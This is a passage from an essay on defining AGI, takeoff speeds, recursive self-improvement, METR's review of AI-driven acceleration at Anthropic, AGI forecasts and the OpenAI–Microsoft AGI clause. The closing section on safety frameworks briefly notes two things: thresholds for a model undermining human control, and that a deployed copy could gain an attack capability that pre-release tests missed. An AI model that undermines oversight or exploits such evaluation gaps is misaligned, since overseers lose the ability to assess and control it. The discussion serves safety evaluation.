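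Long chains of steps can turn gradual improvement into something that looks sudden. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack:

| Success rate for each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

In an attack of about 34 steps that must all succeed, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 90 to 98 percent goes from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which would make the change less abrupt.

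With these thresholds, testers can sometimes give a firm answer about one ability even when a general measurement fails. METR couldn't say whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own test results and on the long-term trend, so its judgement was less independent than a direct measurement would have been.

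A government could attach rules to abilities like these without deciding what AGI is, but it would still have to choose a success rate, and the right one depends on the use. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. On the table's assumptions, a one-in-ten success rate on a 32-step attack requires about 93 percent reliability on each step. A hospital that needed a 32-step procedure to go right 99 times out of 100 would require 99.97 percent, which a steadily improving model might not reach until years later.

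## Whether AI could go from less than general to superintelligent directly

People who expect AI to skip the human-level stage may mean any of three things. In a definitional jump, AGI is defined so strictly that a system is superhuman at nearly everything before it qualifies. In a missing-ability jump, a system that is already superhuman in most ways gains the one ability it lacked. The third possibility is that progress speeds up so much that the human-level stage lasts only a few months.

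In a definitional jump, nothing unusual happens to the machine. In the ten-ability example, the machine already matched top experts at seven abilities when its weakest one reached the median person's level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve suddenly when they become common.

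AI Impacts doubts that unevenness of this kind often causes large leaps, because such unevenness should appear whenever one process replaces another, and large leaps are rare. One reason they are rare is that a new process can replace an old one in stages. Carmakers can sell the bicycle detector as a braking aid years before they can replace the driver. Likewise, an AI that lacks one ability can work alongside people who have it.

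A definitional jump disappears under a looser definition of AGI. If AGI only has to match the median person at most abilities, the machine in the example qualifies four years earlier and then goes through a long human-level stage. The other two possibilities involve a real change in what machines can do or in how quickly they improve.

### Adding a missing ability

Imagine a system that drafts contracts, writes software and reads medical scans better than nearly any professional, but forgets each week's lessons by the next. For it to become superintelligent directly, four things have to happen:

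1. Its other abilities go far beyond the human level while the missing one limits their use.
2. Developers find a way to supply the missing ability.
3. The new ability combines with the old ones, so that tasks needing both become possible.
4. The new ability is strong enough not to hold the others back.

Whether an AI could skip the human-level stage depends largely on how its abilities combine. Suppose a system has 50 times the skill of a typical professional but only 0.01 times the memory. If the two multiply, it performs half as well as the professional on a long project (50 × 0.01 = 0.5), and a human-level memory raises its performance directly to 50 times the professional's. If the weaker ability sets the limit, it performs at 0.01 times the professional's level, and a human-level memory raises it only to the professional's level, so it doesn't skip that stage.

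Real work probably falls between these extremes. A programmer who remembers why the last three designs failed writes better code, so her memory makes her other skills more useful. A family doctor who knows medicine superbly but has an ordinary memory for her patients will still miss things she could catch only by remembering their histories.

AI systems also usually have a partial substitute for the ability they lack. In the case of continual learning, models already keep notes, and companies retrain them in batches. If these substitutes are fairly good, real continual learning will improve a system less than it would improve one with no memory at all.

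### Copies that pool what they learn

Sutskever's scenario starts instead with a machine that learns very well but knows very little. Speaking with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he agreed that such a machine would enter the economy much as a new employee joins a firm, and said that its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

Patel added that copies of the machine could learn every job at the same time and merge what they had learned, which people can't do. He suggested that the result would be functionally superintelligent even if no AI ever improved its own software. When he asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible but didn't address the merging.

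Suppose a company sends 1,000 copies of a model into each of 1,000 occupations for six months, which is Patel's guess at how long a new employee at Sutskever's company takes to become productive. Each copy can then do its own job competently, and the merged model can do all 1,000 jobs, with 500 years of practice in each. If errors fall with the square root of practice, as in the earlier learning curve example, the merged model makes about three and a half times fewer errors than an equally quick learner would after a 40-year career.

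For this to work, the copies need, among other things, some way to tell good work from bad. Sutskever thinks teenagers learn to drive so quickly because they have a reliable general sense of how well they are doing, which he calls a value function. A copy that judged its own work poorly would pass its mistakes on to all the others.

The lessons must also be compatible. Copies that start out identical and then spend months in different jobs may change the same weights in conflicting ways. Even the best method that Lin and colleagues tested caused some forgetting after one set of new facts, and this scheme would merge lessons from a thousand occupations. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop. He has a commercial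 interest in this claim, because he and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

Some of what one copy of an AI learns shouldn't be passed to the others. A copy in one accounts department may learn that invoices above £500 go to a particular manager, which is useless or harmful anywhere else. Hospitals and law firms would also have to allow what copies learned from their confidential records to be shared outside the organisation.

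Finally, some jobs take a long time to learn because their results appear slowly. A thousand copies of an AI managing vineyards would see a thousand harvests in a year, but none would find out in that year how the vines do after ten. Sutskever similarly says that the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

Whether the machine skips the human-level stage depends on how AGI is judged. By the learning standard, it is AGI at release, because it learns as well as a person. By the capability standard, it is less than general at release, and each copy then passes through ordinary competence at its job. But the copies learn their jobs at the same time, so hundreds of abilities could reach the human level within months of one another. As soon as the company merges the copies, the model has a wider range of skills than any person.

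A merged model that knows many jobs would still be some way from superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because tens of thousands of experts collectively know many jobs too. The model would have to use its practice to go well beyond the best people in each field, or find connections between fields that teams of specialists miss. Pooling could plausibly let it exceed any individual, but it is much less certain that it would exceed a whole profession.

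### A compact core of intelligence

A learner as good as Sutskever's could arrive suddenly if general intelligence depends on something fairly simple that nobody has found yet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues for this in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks the human cortex uses a powerful general learning method that language models lack. Once a system built on such a method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months, if the work divided evenly.

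His main evidence is what people have learned. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people have since used them to invent quantum mechanics and land on the Moon. Sutskever draws a similar conclusion from mathematics and programming. He told Patel that he thinks some undiscovered principle of machine learning explains people's ability to learn, but that commercial secrecy kept him from discussing it. He added that a possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume.

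A small group might find such a method. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom, needed only two graphics chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 chips in any one experiment. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer widely only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. If the next method spreads the same way, some time should pass between its discovery and its most powerful use.

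Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a model could pass the human level during training without anyone noticing, because training doesn't pause at human ability. If a 90-day run takes a model past the median person on day 40, and the developers first test it thoroughly on day 90, they may find a system well beyond the human level and have no record of a human-level stage. They could avoid this by testing saved copies every few days, but only if their tests can detect general intelligence.

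Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI will probably cross critical thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's companion site, explains why with an analogy to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.99 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none after 1,000 generations. If each leads to 1.01, they grow to about 21 million. The underlying process is the same in both cases, and a little extra uranium is enough to make the difference.

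They think something similar happened to our ancestors. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. That growth was gradual, yet only humans went on to walk on the Moon. Because nobody knows which change mattered most, they think nobody can say how close AI is to a similar threshold. They suggest that long-term memory or continual learning could be the last thing AI needs to cross it.

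The history of AI gives this analogy only limited support. Yudkowsky and Soares note that models grew from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, a thousandfold increase in four years. The models became much more useful but didn't pass the human level in general, even though they grew by far more than the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that AI had some language and science from the start, so the thresholds that mattered for our ancestors may not exist for machines.

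AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering, and early humans may not have been so far ahead of other hominids at surviving and reproducing. If evolution had selected for technology, chimpanzee-sized brains might have become moderately good at it. A person who grew up alone on an island wouldn't build a rocket, so human success may also owe more to language, which lets a group build up inventions over generations, than to any individual's brain.

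### The case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point about evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Unlike evolution, AI developers try to make systems useful, so they should benefit from each improvement as they go. He also argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and the worse one is easier to build.

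Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever achieved.

People who believe in a compact core can reply that the slightly worse system may be useless. AI Impacts gives the example of half a word processor, which doesn't do half the job. A new learning method might score below language models on every test until shortly before it overtook them, and few people would pay attention to it until then. AI Impacts doubts that an important technology can go from nothing to very high performance without a leap in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The better language models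 become, the less the world's best performance would leap when a new method overtook them, and the longer that method would go unnoticed.

AI Impacts also looked at how often discontinuities, or sudden jumps, occur in other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Computer chess, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five and had found several other likely cases. It left out measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first one always counts as an infinite jump. It found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely near AGI than in other technologies, but it considers the question open.

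This evidence is less reassuring in a field that moves quickly, because a jump of fewer years' progress could be enough. Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a jump of ten years' progress would add 150 points in one release, compared with about 41 for the whole increase from GPT-4 to Astra. But at the recent growth rate, effective compute increases a thousandfold in three years, which could cover much of the distance from AGI to superintelligence. A jump the size of the one in computer chess would be more than enough for that, and AI Impacts' low base rate is for jumps twice as large.

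The ease of copying software can make a jump larger, but it doesn't cause one by itself. When a company releases a better audio player, it can put the program on millions of machines, but most of them already have a slightly worse one. AI Impacts expects AGI to follow the same pattern unless the first AGI is already far better than the AI it replaces.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive improvement means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A simple equation shows why this might fade out or run away:

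growth rate of A = g × A^(λ − β)

A is the AI's research ability, which starts at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, so research effort is proportional to A. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up with more effort. If λ is ½, four times the effort doubles the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as AI gets better.

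The result depends on which exponent is larger. If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, later ones go as follows:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 75 years | Fades |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Stays exponential |
| +0.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years | Accelerates |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. In the last row, the formula then gives infinitely many more doublings in the next six weeks. That can't happen, so limited chips, limited energy or the time experiments take would have to slow the process first.

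Even in this row, each doubling is only somewhat quicker than the last, so A passes through every level on its way up. AI Impacts therefore doesn't count a feedback loop as strictly a discontinuity, though a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity from outside. It adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

A sudden increase in research effort could also speed up progress before the loop had completed one cycle. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research thinks that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers produce the biggest advances today. A company with AI that matched them might run millions of copies. Going from 50 researchers to 5 million would multiply effort by 100,000. With λ at 0.25, progress would be about 18 times faster, and with λ at 0.1,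 only about three times. Transformer also cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that the pace could rise by a factor of 2 to 20, while Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible.

The value of λ depends partly on computing power. Millions of artificial researchers may have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, and most of them would then add little.

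### What happened inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They reviewed test scores, figures on computing, and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

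METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

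The figure depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, using a different argument. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Once he allowed for that, the rest of the trend looked less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

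Shlegeris's reply is fair, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusion. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

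A faster pace is evidence of recursive improvement only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it, but calls this estimate very uncertain, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Those causes could include one-off improvements in method. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

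AI development still depends on people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Most of the speedup came from researchers using AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from quick, informal polls and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a whole company faster.

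A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be right. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 45 percent, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. For a much larger gain, AI would have to take over or shorten the remaining work.

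OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. Taken literally, that means 60 people with the agents are worth 100 without them. This is a gain of about two-thirds, far less than twelvefold, although people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, so they may soon be able to do more of the work alone.

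### Whether the pace has passed twofold

Anthropic's safety policy gives special importance to the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, which only just supports that statement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the twofold line, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

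The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell from the test scores alone whether the pace is above or below two. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters little to whether AI could skip the human-level stage. If a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes three years at the old pace, it takes eighteen months at double the pace, which leaves plenty of time to observe human-level systems. At ten times the pace, it would take less than four months.

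We also can't tell from a doubled pace which row of the feedback table we are in. Progress that doubles its speed once and stays there is still exponential. The acceleration in the last row requires the pace to keep rising. METR found no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent this over the next year, but its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

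The figures also cover mainly tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that, according to METR, AI's scores in mathematics haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

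### Sudden gains on benchmarks

A sudden rise in a score can come from a more capable model, a better harness, or practice on similar tasks. For example, Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model run with different harnesses.

Testers can separate the first two causes by running both the old and the new model on both harnesses. Suppose the old model scores 10 percent on the old harness and 40 on the new one, while the new model scores 30 and 80:

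| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 40% |
| New model | 30% | 80% |

The new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on the old harness and 40 points higher on the new harness. The new harness adds 30 points to the old model's score and 50 to the new model's, so each improvement adds more when combined with the other. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would attribute the whole 70-point gain to the new model.

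A jump from adding a missing ability would show the same pattern, so a gain from a harness may be real. Astra scored higher mainly because it kept its earlier reasoning, and this was a small jump of that kind on one type of task. It suggests that memory can bring out a good deal of ability that a model already has.

To check for targeted practice, testers need problems that require the same ability as the benchmark but have a different format. If a model has got better at working out unfamiliar rules, it should also get better at learning an invented filing system or an unusual card game. If only its score on grid-based video games rises, practice is the likelier explanation. As Ord suggests for Mythos, a gain can also be real but come from a larger training run, in which case it won't recur unless the developer increases the size of the next run by as much again.

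### Telling the three apart

Different observations would point to each possibility:

| What happened | What tests would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | Each ability stays on its earlier trend | Apply a looser definition to old results and see whether the date moves back by years |
| Missing ability | Many long tasks improve together after one change | Switch the new ability off and see whether the gains disappear |
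| Faster progress | Equal gains take less and less time over several releases | Repeat the measurement with new tests and other developers' models |

METR's measurement is a good starting point for the last row. If later assessments by the same method found three times the old pace, and then five, that would be evidence of growing acceleration. If they stayed near twice the old pace, it would look more like a single step up, and a fall back towards the old pace would suggest a temporary gain. The tests would have to include work that is hard to mark, because AI could improve much faster on easy-to-check tasks while still improving slowly on everything else.

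Pooling what the copies learn needs a separate test. A company could train one merged model on the experience of ten copies and another on that of a thousand, then compare each with the best single copy at that copy's own job. If a merged model does worse, the lessons from different copies are interfering with each other. If the merged models do better, and the one trained on a thousand copies does best, the company can make its AI more capable by deploying more copies and pooling their experience.

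A new learning method would be the easiest to miss, because a system using it might at first have little knowledge and fail exams that any language model passes. Testers would see its strength only if they gave it and a language model the same unfamiliar task, with the same few examples, and recorded how quickly each improved.

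## How the definition changes forecasts and decisions

If AI could pass quickly from general intelligence to superintelligence, the date it becomes general matters a good deal. In 2026, informed forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to 2050. They differed partly because forecasters disagreed about how fast AI was improving, and partly because they used "AGI" to mean very different machines.

### Forecasts side by side

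Legg and Hassabis, both of Google DeepMind, each gave a personal forecast in late 2026. Nearly 2,000 people made forecasts on each of the two questions below on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

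| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 25 November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | Human-level cognition, across the full range of human abilities | In two to three years |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
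| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That is close to the median-person standard and much easier to meet than Hassabis's standard.

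Metaculus has to settle its questions by fixed criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question adds a longer Turing test with images and sound, exam and programming questions, and a robotics task in which the system assembles a model car from instructions. Poor robotics could therefore delay the 2032 date even if the system had every cognitive ability a person has. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that Metaculus's criteria still set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

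The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

### The Einstein test

Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives more detail on Hassabis's proposed test for AGI, which is whether an AI can discover general relativity. Developers would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory.

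By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The system would have to use these to reach the idea that matter curves space and time, and then find the equations. If it succeeded, it would be hard to argue that AI can only recombine concepts people have given it.

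The test would be difficult to run. A modern preface to an old textbook could give the answer away, and so could an examiner who asked for a theory of gravity based on curvature. There is also far less text from before 1912 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data. If it produced a thousand candidate theories, somebody would have to pick the right one. The system could do some of this itself by checking the theories against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew that the orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

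The test is an extremely demanding threshold for AGI, but also a narrow one. A system might derive general relativity but be very bad at running a warehouse, and another might do every office job well without ever producing a new theory.

Kanchwala calculates that Hassabis's forecast points to roughly 2028 or 2029, only a year or two after the period to which Legg gives a 65 percent chance. If both men are right, and Hassabis's AGI can pass his own test, AI will go from typical human cognition to Einstein's in about a year or two. The two therefore expect very different things, despite their similar dates. Kanchwala makes a related point about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in January 2025 also said two to three years, but for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". The definitions differ, and the forecasts could be wrong even though the numbers match.

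### How much of the spread definitions explain

The effect of a definition is easiest to see when similar people forecast AGI under two different definitions at the same time. On Metaculus, the forecast date under the harder set of criteria is just over four years later.

Surveys of AI researchers show a much larger effect. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute some of the 69-year gap to the time the economy would need to adopt the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that outperforms people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Much of the gap probably comes from what respondents picture when they read each question. Sarma and colleagues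 say that a change of framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasters also predict different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between capability and effect may be shorter than it was for electricity, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

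If one forecaster gives a harder standard a better chance than another gives an easier one by the same date, their definitions can't explain the disagreement, because anything that meets the harder standard also meets the easier one. Legg's 65 percent chance of minimal AGI and a 35 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI in the same period may reflect the same view of progress, since the second standard is much harder.

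The Forecasting Research Institute's median date is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, although it should be earlier because the institute's definition requires less skill, the 90th percentile of professionals instead of the top experts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the institute's definition covers *every* non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures Project requires *virtually* all tasks. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and agreement could take a while. These differences seem unlikely to account for twenty years, so most of the gap is probably disagreement about progress.

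Some of the difference between forecasts may come from when they were made. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI employee, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, everyone in the group expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Under their model, the speed-up they inferred from that report had less than a 4 percent chance of happening. The definition hadn't changed, and the Metaculus figures and the expert survey both predate the report.

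People who share a definition and have read the same evidence still disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. Lifland and colleagues also got different dates for this milestone from different methods. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the recent speed-up, the median was February 2027. When they extended the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them, they got mid-2028.

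Experts don't agree on precise questions either. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and people could still argue over whether AI or Alpöge has now solved it.

Definitions explain only some of the differences among the forecasts for 2027 to 2029, because people also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. Forecasts for 2050 differ from these mostly because people disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

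### From AGI to superintelligence

Few forecasters date both AGI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project comes closest, and the gap it expects between them has varied. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Around the same time, the group's main model gave later dates, which are summarised in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's.

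| Forecast | Starting point | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, as published | Full automation of coding, in 2027 | In 2027 | Less than a year |
| *AI 2027*, at 65% of its pace | Full automation of coding, late 2027 | Mid-2029 | About a year and a half |
| The group's model, around January 2026 | Autonomous coding, early 2030s | 2034 | Up to about four years |
| A simple model in the November 2026 update | Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 | About a year from November 2026 | Less than a year |

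The last row assumes that AI research can keep accelerating through better software, without more chips. That is the accelerating case of the feedback equation, and the evidence from Anthropic doesn't yet show that we are in it.

None of these gaps starts from AGI as the median-person standard defines it. A system could automate coding and still be unable to do many other jobs, or match the median person at most things and still write worse software than a professional. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, which is as good as the best humans. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The step from one to the other is short partly because the group's AGI is already so capable.

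Mowshowitz goes further and counts the Superhuman AI Researcher as a form of superintelligence. He also calls top-expert-dominating AI superintelligence, so the same machine could be AGI in one forecast and superintelligence in another. Someone who takes the AGI date from the first forecast and the superintelligence date from the second might conclude that there is no gap between AGI and superintelligence.

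The gap between AGI and superintelligence is longer if AGI means matching the median person rather than top experts. In the ten-ability example, AI took three years to go from matching the median person at everything to matching top experts at everything, and superintelligence would come later still. Two forecasters who put the gap at one year and five years may therefore expect the same progress but define AGI differently.

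### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The companies changed the way to establish this several times:

| Date | How the companies would know | What depended on it |
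|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond OpenAI's charter | Microsoft would sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 (reported in 2024) | OpenAI has systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, some research rights and its share of revenue |
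| April 2026 | No process | Nothing |

Even the profit test, which looks the most objective, would have required someone to predict future earnings unless everyone waited for the money to come in. It concerned systems *able* to generate the profit, not only those that already had.

The panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but the companies' announcement didn't explain what the experts should look for. Without an independent judge, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. Bostrom told TRT World that, in practice, AGI might be the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its obligations to Microsoft.

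Microsoft and OpenAI first made the AGI clause in their contract less important and then removed it. By October 2025, Microsoft had secured its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, with or without AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, its licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments are capped in total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) cites a source who put OpenAI's rate at 20 percent of revenue. Exame notes that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI.

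When Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era" 129 days later, the contract did not change. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, which would have needed evidence.

The launch provided little evidence about whether Astra met the charter's definition. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, but it published no GDPval score for Astra at the launch. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the missing score doesn't rule out AGI, and that even a high score wouldn't have proved it, because the tasks are much shorter than real jobs.

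### Rules for named capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks avoid this problem by tying precautions to specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's covered all of these areas, as well as harmful manipulation of people and signs that a model might undermine human control.

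These thresholds can take effect before AGI exists. Testers can check a particular ability fairly directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network. Pei Wang told TRT World that writing one regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible", but a rule about cyberattacks doesn't need a definition of AGI.

However, a list of named abilities covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and most tests measure only what a model can do when it is tested. A model might fail every test of attacking factory control systems but be able to keep learning after release. After six months of maintaining such systems, a customer's copy might be able to attack them, and the original test result would no longer apply to it. Testers could repeat the tests regularly, or measure how quickly the model learns a harmless skill of similar difficulty.

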